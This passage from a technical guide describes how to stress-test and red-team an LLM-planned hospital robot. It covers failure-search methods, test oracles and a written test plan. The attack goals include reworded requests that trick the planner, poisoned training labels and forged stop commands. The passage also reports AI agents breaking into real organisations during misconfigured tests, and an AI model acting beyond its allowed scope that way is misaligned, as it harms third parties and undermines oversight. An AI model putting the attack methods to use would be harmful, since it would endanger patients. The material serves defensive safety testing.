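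The search program doesn't need access to the internal state of the system it tests. Lee and colleagues had it choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator and return to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that led there. Replaying works only if the same seeds always produce the same run, but the hospital robot's language model can give different plans for the same request. Calling the model is also slow. If each run needed one 3-second call, a search of 2,000 runs would wait 100 minutes for plans. Testers can avoid both problems by recording one plan, searching for disturbances that make the robot fail while carrying it out, and then repeating the worst cases with the language model connected.

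The aircraft study tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search varied how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Monte Carlo sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

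The 18% is the search's success rate and a poor guide to how often ACAS X fails. On about 6 million simulated encounters that nobody had steered towards failure, a later version had a near-collision rate of 0.017%. The situations the search found were more useful to the developers than its success rate. In several of the three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages between the aircraft led all three to receive the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which suggests the search was finding real weaknesses. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters without a near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

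### Reinforcement learning and the pedestrian crossing

The second search method trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network takes in the simulation's state and outputs a probability distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network so that disturbances with high rewards become more likely.

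*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the car's sensor errors. Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios. In the table, a score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Score, tree search | Score, reinforcement learning |
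|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The paper states that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. These percentages depend on the researchers' decision to multiply the average number of steps in a single tree search by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. Compared with a single tree search, reinforcement learning used 16% of the steps in the first scenario, 43 times as many in the second and 6% in the third. Reinforcement learning still found likelier collisions than tree search did, even after the researchers removed the small sensor errors that tree search had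 left in its paths. For the hospital, tree search is a sensible first choice when failures are easy to reach, and a network is worth training when they aren't.

The car followed a deliberately simple rule and ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, so the results don't describe a real self-driving car. This rule was to blame for the collision in the second scenario, and the pedestrian was to blame in the other two.

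Each of these searches used one fixed starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead trained one network over a range of starting positions and speeds for the car and the pedestrian, which they divided into 32 regions. Starting from the centre of each region, the network found collisions in 25 cases, compared with 21 for tree search. Networks trained separately for each centre found 29 or 30, depending on the design. But when the general network could start anywhere in a region, it found a collision in all 32, and the most likely of these collisions did not start from a centre. A hospital that tests its robot from a short list of starting points may likewise miss the worst one.

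### Repeated and unavoidable failures

A search can also find the same failure thousands of times. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that computes an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. A failure was a turn whose length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. Each method had 5,000 runs:

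| Method | Failures | Run with first failure |
|---|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method, which shifts random sampling towards failures | 24 | 249 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Sampling from a database of real routes | 0 | none |

AST was clearly the best at producing failures, but many of its 4,394 failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and the search kept making small changes to failures it had already found. The more interesting cases, which only AST found, had waypoints that were close together but not identical. The researchers would still have to run the failures on the complete flight management system to learn whether any of them matter in flight.

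Other failures are unavoidable for any planner. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to fix both problems by changing the reward.

Adding a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found made the search's results more varied. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the ordinary reward had produced 25 failures, all of which involved a pedestrian walking into or too close to a car. With the bonus, 15 of the 25 failures were still of this kind, but in four a car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six one car followed another too closely. The bonus depended only on the shapes of the paths. Identical paths can have different causes, such as a sensor error in one run and a late plan in another, so testers should also group failures by which component went wrong first.

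To exclude unavoidable failures, the researchers counted a collision only if the car had also behaved improperly for more than a set share of the run. They judged its behavior by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that specify how hard each party must brake once a situation becomes dangerous. Most collisions found with the ordinary reward were not the car's fault, whereas in every collision found with this changed reward, the car had responded improperly at some point.

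A rule of this kind can exclude too many failures. If the hospital robot passed a ward door at full speed and hit a patient who stepped out, the collision would be excluded as long as the robot braked hard once the patient appeared. Patients may also be confused or unsteady, and a hospital can't blame them for moving unpredictably. The testers should therefore list the excluded failures separately and ask whether an earlier decision could have prevented them.

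They also need to check the search software, since a broken search can produce an empty list of failures, just as a safe robot can. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examined a tool that other researchers had treated as state of the art and found severe bugs in its original code. The hospital can easily check its own search by disabling the simulated robot's slowing near people and seeing whether the search finds the resulting breaches of SR2.

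### Comparing two versions

When the manufacturer updates the robot, the hospital mainly wants to know what has got worse. Differential stress testing simulates the new and old versions side by side. The search receives a reward when the new version fails and a penalty when the old version fails, so it looks for situations that only the old version handles safely.

Lee and colleagues used this to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. In 28 of these 27,000 paths, the aircraft nearly collided when using ACAS X but not when using TCAS. The reverse search found 39 paths where only TCAS failed. The 28 paths came from only 10 encounters and the 39 from only 22, so the difference between the two totals is a poor measure of how much safer ACAS X is. The individual cases are more informative. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later,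 which reduces unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

Both simulations receive the same random seeds, but the disturbances can differ once the two versions stop behaving the same way. If the old robot waits at a corner and the new one drives on, the simulated patient may walk differently in each run. Before attributing the failure to the update, testers should replay it with the patient following the same path in both versions.

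### Measuring how close a run came to a breach

Falsification is a related kind of failure search that pays no attention to probability. It gives each run a number that is positive if the robot kept the requirement and negative if it broke it, and then tries to make that number as low as possible with a standard optimisation method. For SR2, with *d*(*t*) as the distance to the nearest person in metres and *v*(*t*) as the speed in metres per second, the number is

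*r* = the minimum over all *t* of max(*d*(*t*) − 1, 0.3 − *v*(*t*))

The maximum is used because the robot can comply at any moment either by being more than 1 m away or by being slow enough. The minimum picks out the worst moment of the run. Suppose the simulator records three moments as the robot approaches a patient.

| Distance | Speed | *d* − 1 | 0.3 − *v* | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
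| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 m | 0.25 m/s | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The smallest value is 0.05, so the robot complied, but only just. If the patient takes a small step forward and is 0.8 m away at the second moment, the value there becomes −0.2 and the robot has broken SR2. A simple pass or fail would have given the search no hint that the first run was nearly a failure. (A value of exactly 0 needs a separate check, because a robot at 0.3 m/s still complies.)

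The formula compares metres with metres per second, so 10 cm counts as much as 0.1 m/s. Multiplying either term by a positive constant never changes whether a run counts as a breach, but it changes which near misses the search explores further. Testers can try two or three scalings and see whether they lead to different failures.

This works well for motion planners, because a small change in the scene usually changes the distance or speed a little. Task planners are harder to test this way. Suppose testers measure SR1 by the robot's distance from the closed ward. If the robot takes the other corridor, it may stay 20 m away however they move the beds, until one more bed makes the planner switch routes and the robot drives into the ward. The distance doesn't show how close the planner was to switching. With a planner that compares routes by cost, testers can instead use the difference in cost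 between the chosen route and the forbidden one. With a language model, they may be able to use the probability the model gave to the forbidden plan, if their access level lets them see it.

### Deciding whether the planner was at fault

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes all the randomness in the simulation. The test oracle then passes or fails the run's history of events.

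Such an oracle detects a breach but can't show whether the planner caused it. If two beds have trapped the robot in front of a fire door, even a perfect planner might have done no better. AI planning research addresses this problem in work on action-policy testing. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action for each state. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) counts a failure as a bug only if some other policy would have done better from the same state.

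To confirm a bug, testers would ideally compare the policy's plan with the best possible one. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut et al., 2023) notes that this is as hard as finding the best plan, so it is impractical as a quick test. Several oracles need less computation but give a definite answer only in some cases.

One method uses bounds on how well any plan could have done. Suppose the hospital robot blocks the door for 90 seconds. If testers find a plan that would have blocked it for less than 60, the planner is at fault, and that plan need not be the best one possible. If they can prove that every plan would have blocked the door for at least 90 seconds, because moving the beds takes that long, the planner is not at fault. *Debugging a Policy* analyses both kinds of bound. Its test cases came from random walks steered towards states where the policy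 did badly or that the search had not yet visited. These walks found bugs more effectively than unguided ones.

Eisenhut and colleagues test a policy on pairs of states. If state *t* is easier than state *s* but the policy does worse in *t*, the policy has a bug in *t*. For example, if the robot gets past the fire door with two trolleys in the corridor but gets stuck when a porter removes one, the planner must be at fault, since the route it took before is still free. The tester doesn't need to work out the best plan for either state. The method does require *t* to be easier than *s*, which removing a trolley doesn't guarantee, because the trolley might have been keeping people out of the robot's way.

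A third option is to run another planner on the same case, as *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) proposes. If the robot's previous software handled the case safely, a safe plan existed. Differential stress testing already runs both versions, so it produces this evidence as a by-product. If both versions fail, testers can't tell whether the planner was at fault, because the versions may share a mistake.

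AIProbe, the tool in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025), uses an independent search-based planner to check whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal while avoiding a list of bad states. The planner doesn't need a model of the surroundings, because it can try actions in the simulator and observe the results. Its search has a maximum depth, so its failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

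The judge may also have information that the robot lacked. In the deleted-closure case, a planner with the correct map would easily avoid ward 2, but the robot's planner had no way to detect that the ward was closed. Testers should therefore check whether the robot could have found the safe plan with the information it had.

| What the testers find | Is the planner at fault? | Where to look for a repair |
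|---|---|---|
| A safe plan existed and the robot had the information to find it | Yes | The planner |
| A safe plan existed, but the robot's information was false or missing | No | The map, the sensors or the protection of messages |
| No safe plan existed from that state | Not from that state on | Earlier decisions, the building or the requirement |
| Nobody can tell | Undecided | A longer search for a safe plan |

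All four still count as breaches of the requirement, because a patient who can't get out through the fire door is in the same danger whether or not the planner caused the problem.

An oracle may have to judge more than safety. *MET-MAPF* (2025), on route planning for several robots, points out that checking for arrival without collisions is not enough, because a robot might take a needlessly long path. In the hospital, long detours would delay samples and lead to more encounters with patients.

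Developers can also use the bugs to improve the planner, as Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) do in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. Once developers have trained the planner on a failure, though, the hospital needs new cases to test whether the planner has improved in general.

### Stops that nothing in the scene requires

A planner that stops unnecessarily passes most collision tests. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for this kind of failure. They tested it on three planners from open-source self-driving software, assuming an attacker who could only place ordinary objects in or near the road. The tool found nine previously unknown weaknesses that could make a car stop permanently or abandon a manoeuvre although it had room to continue.

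PlanFuzz makes it easier to decide whether a safe plan existed by building scenes in which one plainly does. It uses planning invariants, which are conditions under which the car's decision should not change. For example, objects beside the road that don't obstruct the car should not stop it. PlanFuzz moves the objects within those limits and records a failure if the car stops anyway. It guides the search by measuring how close the planner came to making the wrong decision, which also helps with the sudden switches that make task planners hard to search.

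The hospital can write a similar rule for SR4. If the trolleys near a fire door leave a clear passage at least 1.5 m wide, and nobody is in it, the robot must not stop in front of the door. The search may vary the number, angle and position of the trolleys, as long as the passage stays clear and at least 1.5 m wide. Each failure it finds shows how a visitor could trap the robot just by moving trolleys. The rule has to allow for other things the robot can sense, such as a low cable on the floor, which could be a good reason to stop.

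### Replaying simulated runs on the real robot

A simulated failure depends on a simulated lidar, floor and patient, so testers have to replay some of the runs on the real robot. They should replay passes as well as failures, because replaying only failures can show how many were false alarms but not how many dangers the simulator missed.

Suppose the hospital's search produces 10,000 simulated runs, of which 500 are failures. The testers choose 20 passes at random and 20 failures from different groups, so that they don't replay one fault 20 times. They run all 40 in a closed hall, where a dummy on a motorised base follows the simulated patient's path.

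| Result in simulation | Failed on the real robot | Passed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failed (20) | 13 | 7 |
| Passed (20) | 2 | 18 |

The outcomes agree in 31 of 40 cases, or about 78%. If the same shares held for all 10,000 runs, there would be 325 real failures among the 500 simulated failures and 950 among the 9,500 simulated passes. The simulator would therefore have missed about three quarters of the real failures. This estimate is very rough, because two failures in 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Testers should still report each row separately, because the overall agreement rate doesn't show how many real failures the simulator missed.

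*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont et al., 2020) compared simulation results with track tests of a real self-driving car. The researchers described traffic scenes in a formal language, searched simulated versions for unsafe ones, and ran a selection on a test track. About 63% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, so simulation was a good way to choose track tests. It could not replace them, because about 7% of the cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track.

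A failure that occurs only in simulation takes time to investigate, but it may be a real failure that happens in, say, one run out of three. It may also occur because the simulated floor is more slippery than the real one, or because the dummy arrived a fifth of a second late in the physical test. Testers can distinguish these explanations by repeating the physical run several times and feeding the dummy's measured path back into the simulator. If the simulated robot now passes, the physical run did not match the original simulated scenario. If it still fails while the real robot keeps passing, the simulator models the robot or the building incorrectly.

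A failure that occurs only on the real robot is more serious, because something that matters is missing from the simulation. Suppose the robot's lidar stops detecting the dummy beside a polished steel lift door, and the simulated door reflects nothing. Every test the robot passed in simulation near a lift is then doubtful, including those nobody replayed on the real robot. The testers should add the reflections to the simulator, repeat the search near all the lifts, and replay a new sample of the passed tests there on the real robot. They need a new sample because the two cases that exposed the error can't also show that it has been fixed.

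## Writing the test plan

The hospital's testers now have 12 attack goals and several methods for pursuing them. Before the first attack, the testers and the hospital agree in writing on which robot to test, what the testers may do to it, how often they will try, what counts as a pass, and who can stop the work. The plan protects people in the building and keeps anyone from changing the question after seeing the results.

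Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) set out the general form of such a plan in NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. The plan should state the scope, who may carry out the test, the logistics, how to handle sensitive data, and what to do in an incident. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a template for US government penetration-test contracts, still lists the guide. The guide deals with computer networks, so a plan for a robot also needs a test oracle, a set number of attempts, pass criteria, and rules for moving a heavy machine near people.

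### The robot and its surroundings

The plan identifies the exact system under test. For the hospital robot, it lists the versions of the language model and its standing instructions, the motion planner, the plan checker's rules, the software that recognises people, the safety controller's program, and the map. If the language model runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier might replace it without changing its name, so the hospital asks the supplier to keep the same version until the test ends. The plan also lists the operating conditions, such as wet and dry floors, full and empty cabinets, and quiet and crowded corridors.

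Freezing the software makes the first attempt comparable with the last, but it leaves known flaws in place for weeks. The hospital therefore freezes only the test robot, which keeps the old version until the testers have finished. Testers report a critical flaw as soon as they confirm it, as NIST advises, and the manufacturer repairs the robots in service immediately.

The hospital tests a spare robot because a failed test on one in service could block a corridor. Testing a spare gives less realistic results. NIST warns that test systems usually differ from the real ones and that testers can miss vulnerabilities as a result, so the plan lists every known difference.

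### Choosing an access level

With full access, testers can read the planner's instructions, the plan checker's rules and the logs, so they find more flaws per day, though some may be flaws no outsider could discover. Testers with no access start with only what an outsider would know, but they may spend most of a week just learning how the robot works. If they then fail, the hospital has learned little about what an attacker with a year to spend could do.

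The best-documented plan for red-teaming autonomous vehicles includes more than one level of access to the system. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited companies to help build a red team for vehicles that use AI, with a self-driving ground vehicle as the first target and a rotary-wing drone as the second. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four access levels: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. It doesn't define them, but the first three usually mean full knowledge of the system's internals, partial knowledge, and being able only to send inputs and observe outputs. Hidden-box presumably means that the team can't try out inputs beforehand.

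Comparing the levels shows how much an attack depends on inside information. If an attack works equally well at every level, keeping the design secret does not help prevent it.

SABER's red team also has to break in, because DARPA provides no passwords, model weights or ready-made back doors. This is realistic, but a team that can't get in learns nothing about what the vehicle would have done next. The hospital therefore tests the break-in and the robot's response separately. A penetration test checks whether anyone can delete a ward closure, while the 50 attempts for that attack goal start with the closure already deleted. A real attacker would have to succeed at both steps, so a 90% breach rate in the 50 attempts would not mean that 90% of attackers would succeed.

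For the 12 attack goals, the testers may know everything about the robot but may use only what the attacker they are playing would have. For example, a tester playing a visitor can study the planner's code for a week but then has to cause the breach with trolleys. The result overstates what a typical visitor could do but comes closer to the worst any visitor could do.

The penetration testers work for four days without inside access, then for six days with the design documents and a staff login. NIST recommends this order when the same people do both parts, because testers can't forget what they have learned about the system's internals.

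### Who does the testing

*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI systems against tampering, says that cybersecurity teams typically lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may lack experience of breaking into well-defended systems. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in individual models and neglects how models, users and surroundings interact. They recommend teams with several kinds of expertise.

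SABER combines attacks that use physical objects, such as printed patterns, with attacks on AI models, computer intrusion, and electronic warfare (here, interfering with sensors and radio signals). In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says earlier work focused too much on the model, when an attacker could also use the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

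The hospital hires a penetration tester who knows radio, a specialist in language models, and a robotics engineer who understands planners and lidar. It adds a ward nurse, because the others don't know which doors are open at mealtimes or what a plausible request sounds like. NIST similarly advises adding an expert on the system when ordinary security testers don't know the equipment.

The manufacturer's own engineers would need less preparation and cost less. But they may share the designers' assumptions, and NIST warns of a conflict of interest when the person who assesses a system must also fix the problems found. Outside testers bring a fresh view, but the hospital has to vet them because they'll learn how to attack its robots. The hospital chooses outsiders who report to its safety officer. An engineer from the manufacturer answers their questions but can't veto an attack or edit the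 report.

The plan also records which staff know about the test. In a covert test, managers know but the staff responsible for security don't, so the hospital can see how those staff respond when they don't expect a test. Covert tests cost more and carry more risk. For example, a nurse who believes a robot is out of control might hurt herself trying to stop it. As a compromise, the hospital tells staff in its training ward that tests will happen that month but not exactly when, and an observer who knows about the attack stands nearby.

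### How SABER scores its red team

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his slides for prospective bidders, defines the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. The team may use unlimited computing, but DARPA counts it in the score. Each vehicle undergoes four field experiments over nine months. The first uses only existing tools and sets the baseline score. The targets for the next three are 10%, 20% and 40% above that baseline. DARPA expects each event to last at least seven days.

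The baseline event is worth copying, because without a starting measurement nobody can tell whether a team or a robot has improved. The formula is less suitable for a safety test. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed at the maximum time and cost scores 1 / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 1.43. An instant, free attack that has no effect scores 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67. The useless attack scores higher whenever *P* has less than two thirds of the weight. A team can also reach the 40% target without doing any more damage. If *P*, *T* and *C* all start at 0.5, cutting *T* and *C* by about 71% each is enough.

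The slides also list the drone's mission failure rate as its performance measure under attack, which appears to be a mistake. If an attack cuts mission success from 80% to 20%, failure rises to 80%, and *P* is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, as if the attack had no effect. DARPA's announcement compares the same performance measure with and without the attack, which gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

A combined score is defensible for DARPA's purpose, which is to reveal a range of trade-offs between damage, time and cost. The hospital should report the three separately. It also needs a different measure of damage, because SABER's ground exercise rewards attacks that lower the vehicle's average speed, and a slow delivery robot may still meet all of SR1 to SR4.

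SABER's scope is also too narrow for the hospital. The programme counts only effects on a vehicle's AI components and excludes, for example, taking over the steering directly. That rule would remove the forged and delayed stop commands from the hospital's list, since neither involves a learned component. SABER also leaves out language models and doesn't aim to improve the vehicles' defences, although the red team will share feedback with their developers.

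Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER award to BAE Systems, which SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates to 1 February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the 24-month schedule started with BAE's award, the first field event was due in June 2026 and the last is due in November 2027. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any field results by October 2026. It may never publish them in full, because some of the work is secret and DARPA reviews every publication in advance. SABER is therefore a useful example of planning, but no public evidence yet shows how well the plan works.

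### Attempts and stopping rules

The earlier ward 2 example used 200 attempts for one attack goal. Doing the same for all 12 goals would take 2,400 attempts, which the hospital can't afford, so it pays for 50 per goal, or 600 in total. With fewer attempts, the results are less certain. Even if all 50 attempts at a goal failed, the true breach rate could still be about 6%. The hospital gives every goal the same number of attempts, rather than giving more to the most dangerous ones, because its severity scores are too rough to justify finer distinctions.

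Testers first spend half a day on each goal developing attacks against the frozen robot, with full feedback on why attempts fail. They then choose their ten best variations and run each five times with different random seeds. Only these 50 runs count toward the success rate, so testers can adapt as a real attacker would without their failed experiments lowering it.

A stopping rule is needed because testers are tempted to move on once they have found a breach. If they stop at the first one and divide one breach by the number of attempts, a true rate of *p* produces an average reported rate of

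(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ln(1 / *p*)

For a true rate of 10%, that is about 26%. The hospital therefore runs all 50 attempts even if the first ten all end in a breach. This takes longer, but after a repair the hospital will want an accurate rate from before it to compare with the new one.

The plan also defines what makes a run invalid, such as a simulator crash. Somebody who hasn't seen the outcome decides whether a run is invalid, and the testers log and repeat any invalid run. Otherwise, they might discard an awkward breach as a technical fault.

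The penetration test has a time limit instead of a fixed number of attempts, because nobody knows in advance how many weaknesses there are. The limit controls the cost, but the testers may not have found everything when they reach it, so their report includes what they would have tried next. If they are partway into the map server or the stop handset on the last day, they may use up to three days from the reserve.

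### Rules for physical tests

NIST (2008) defines rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before a security test begins. For the hospital robot, they start with the order in which testers may expose people and equipment to an attack:

1. Run the attack in simulation.
2. Repeat it on the robot with its wheels off the floor.
3. Repeat it in a closed hall with the robot on a tether and limited to 0.3 m/s.
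4. Remove the tether and raise the speed to 1 m/s only if the attack needs it.

At 0.3 m/s the robot has 9% of its full-speed kinetic energy, so early mistakes do much less damage. But a robot limited to 0.3 m/s can't break SR2, so a clean result from the third step would not be evidence that it meets that requirement. The SR2 attacks therefore have to continue to the fourth step. Soft dummies on motorised bases replace patients throughout, and everyone stays behind a barrier.

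The observers need a stop device that is fully independent of the robot's own. Two of the attacks interfere with the robot's stop handset, so an observer who relied on it could be unable to stop the robot just when the attack worked. The hospital fits a separate switch that cuts power to the motors and applies a mechanical brake, and the testers check it every morning.

Anyone present may halt a test without giving a reason. Only the safety officer may restart it, after the team has explained what happened. If the robot had already broken a requirement, the breach counts; otherwise, the testers record the run as halted and repeat it. If the person who stops the run is playing a nurse, the run counts as it stands, because staff intervention is part of the scenario.

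Testers attack the handset's signal in a shielded room, since stray transmissions could disturb other hospital equipment. They use invented patient names, encrypt their recordings, and delete them on an agreed date. They also protect the plan and the findings, because an attacker who had both would know where the robot is weakest.

### Keeping the attack inside the test

The plan has separate lists of what the testers may attack and what they must leave alone. The second list includes the live map server, patient records, the robots in service, and the language model supplier's servers. If the scope includes someone else's equipment or networks, the owner usually has to agree in writing as well.

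A written list of what is in scope isn't enough when software chooses the next step. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Testers should therefore cut off the agent's connections to everything outside the scope, whatever instructions they give it, and check this before every session by trying to reach an outside address.

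The hospital robot needs one exception to the network isolation because its task planner has to contact the language model. The testers send those requests through a relay that can reach only that service and records all traffic. Any AI agent they use for the penetration test runs on the isolated network without access to the relay, and the agent's passwords work only on that network.

The testers log who did what, when, with which tool and against which machine, so the hospital can tell their actions from those of a real intruder. If the testers find signs of an intruder, they stop testing and call the hospital's security team, and the safety officer decides with that team when to resume.

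### The hospital's completed plan

In most cells, a simulator sends data to a spare set of the robot's computers, so the real planners, plan checker and safety controller respond to simulated corridors. "Planted" means that the testers make the change directly, as if an intruder had already got in.

| Attack goal | Method | What testers may use | Where the 50 attempts run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR1: a request claims that the ward has reopened | Reworded requests | Ward tablet | Simulator |
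| SR1: moved trolleys make one corridor look like another | Failure search | Trolleys | Simulator |
| SR1: someone deletes the closure | Planted change | Copy of the map | Simulator |
| SR2: the robot takes a patient leaning on a trolley for part of it | Failure search | Trolleys and simulated patients | Simulator |
| SR2: wrong labels teach the software to overlook wheelchair users | Planted change | Training data | Simulator, with retrained software |
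| SR3: a new request restarts the robot before staff release the stop | Reworded requests | Ward tablet | Robot with wheels off the floor |
| SR3: the handset's command arrives late or not at all | Planted delay | Handset's radio link | Robot with wheels off the floor, shielded room |
| SR4: a bogus pick-up beside the door | Reworded requests | Ward tablet | Simulator |
| SR4: beds trap the robot at the door | Failure search | Beds | Simulator |
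| SR4: a phantom obstacle halts the robot at the door | Planted readings | Lidar data | Simulator |
| SR4: someone moves a loading point beside the door | Planted change | Copy of the map | Simulator |
| SR4: a forged stop command halts the robot at the door | Planted message | Handset's radio link | Robot with wheels off the floor, shielded room |

The testers use the wording of each requirement as the test oracle, checking it against independent measurements to decide whether the robot passed. In simulation, they use the simulator's true positions, never the robot's world model. In the hall, ceiling cameras track the robot and the dummies, and a clock starts when somebody presses the stop button. For runs with the wheels off the floor, the testers measure wheel movement and simulate the robot's position.

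The work takes 40 working days, in this order:

| Work | Amount | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 ordinary deliveries in simulation and 40 replays to check the simulator | 5 |
| Penetration test | Four days without access, six with documents and a staff login | 10 |
| Attack development | Half a day for each of 12 goals | 6 |
| Counted attempts | 12 × 50 = 600 | 10 |
| Hardware replays | Five for each goal, 60 in total | 5 |
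| Reserve | Invalid runs and any extra penetration testing | 4 |

An attempt takes six minutes on average, so 600 take 60 hours, or ten six-hour days. On the real robot, where the team has to reset the scene each time, an attempt takes about half an hour. Running all 600 there would take 50 days, so the hospital replays only a sample.

The robot passes an attack goal if it doesn't break the requirement in any of the 50 attempts or five replays, so it can fail because of one freak run. After a failure, the robot can be used only if the manufacturer repairs the weakness or the hospital restricts the robot's use, for example by keeping it out of corridors with fire doors. The robot passes the penetration test if the testers find no way to change the map or interfere with the stop command. It must also complete at least 95 of the 100 ordinary deliveries, so that it can't pass by refusing to work.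 If it creates a hazard without breaking a requirement, such as by waiting twice at a fire door for 59 seconds, the safety officer decides whether the requirement needs changing.

### Signs of a bad plan

If the pass criteria have no date, somebody may have written them after seeing the results. Three breaches in 50 attempts is 6%, which fails a limit of 5% but passes a limit of 10%, and a team under pressure can argue for either limit. The hospital signs its criteria before the baseline and gives a copy to someone outside the project.

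The schedule can also show whether the testers are independent. If the test ends two days before the launch, the manufacturer has no time to repair anything serious. Testers who report to the manager responsible for the launch will know this and may hesitate to report a flaw that would delay it. A plan should leave time for repairs and let the testers deliver their report directly to the hospital.

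Another warning sign is a rule that freezes the defence and also forbids the testers to adapt their attacks. Freezing the defence is reasonable, but a fixed list of attacks measures only how the robot copes with an attacker who never learns, and developers may have trained the planner on the same list. Against RoboGuard, feedback nearly doubled the attackers' success rate. If the budget is too small for both attack development and 600 attempts, the hospital should make fewer attempts and keep the development time.

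## What successful and failed attacks show about safety

If independent cameras record the hospital robot entering a closed ward in one of 50 attempts, the claim that it cannot do so under those conditions is false, regardless of what happened in the other 49. If all 50 attempts fail, the hospital has learned much less, because the next attempt might have succeeded, or a more skilled tester might have found a successful attack a week later.

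Software makes this asymmetry worse. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) repeats the computer scientist John Rushby's explanation that a bridge responds smoothly to load, so engineers can test a few critical points and predict what happens in between. Software can change its behaviour abruptly, so one good run is a poor guide to a slightly different one. The hospital robot's braking distance changes smoothly with speed, so tests at 0.8 and 1 m/s are a good guide to 0.9 m/s, but its choice of corridor can switch when somebody adds one more bed.

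Failed attacks support only a claim limited to the attacks the testers tried, the effort they spent and the access they had. The hospital can claim that testers who knew the design spent half a day developing requests, then made 50 attempts from a ward tablet in the simulator, and that none of them got the robot into a closed ward. This falls far short of showing that the robot does not enter closed wards, because an attacker could change any of the test conditions.

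A successful attack shows that a breach can happen but not how often. An attack that worked only in simulation may not work on the real robot.

### How much 50 attempts can show

Suppose each of 50 attempts at one attack goal has the same chance *p* of causing a breach, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all 50 fail is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 5.8%. If *p* were higher, all 50 would fail less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound on *p*.

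| Clean result | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Simulator time at six minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 5 | 45% | 30 minutes |
| 0 in 50 | 5.8% | 5 hours |
| 0 in 299 | 1% | 30 hours |
| 0 in 2,995 | 0.1% | 300 hours |

As the first row shows, the five hardware replays for each goal can prove little by themselves. Running the last row's attempts on the real robot, at half an hour each, would take about 250 six-hour days for a single attack goal.

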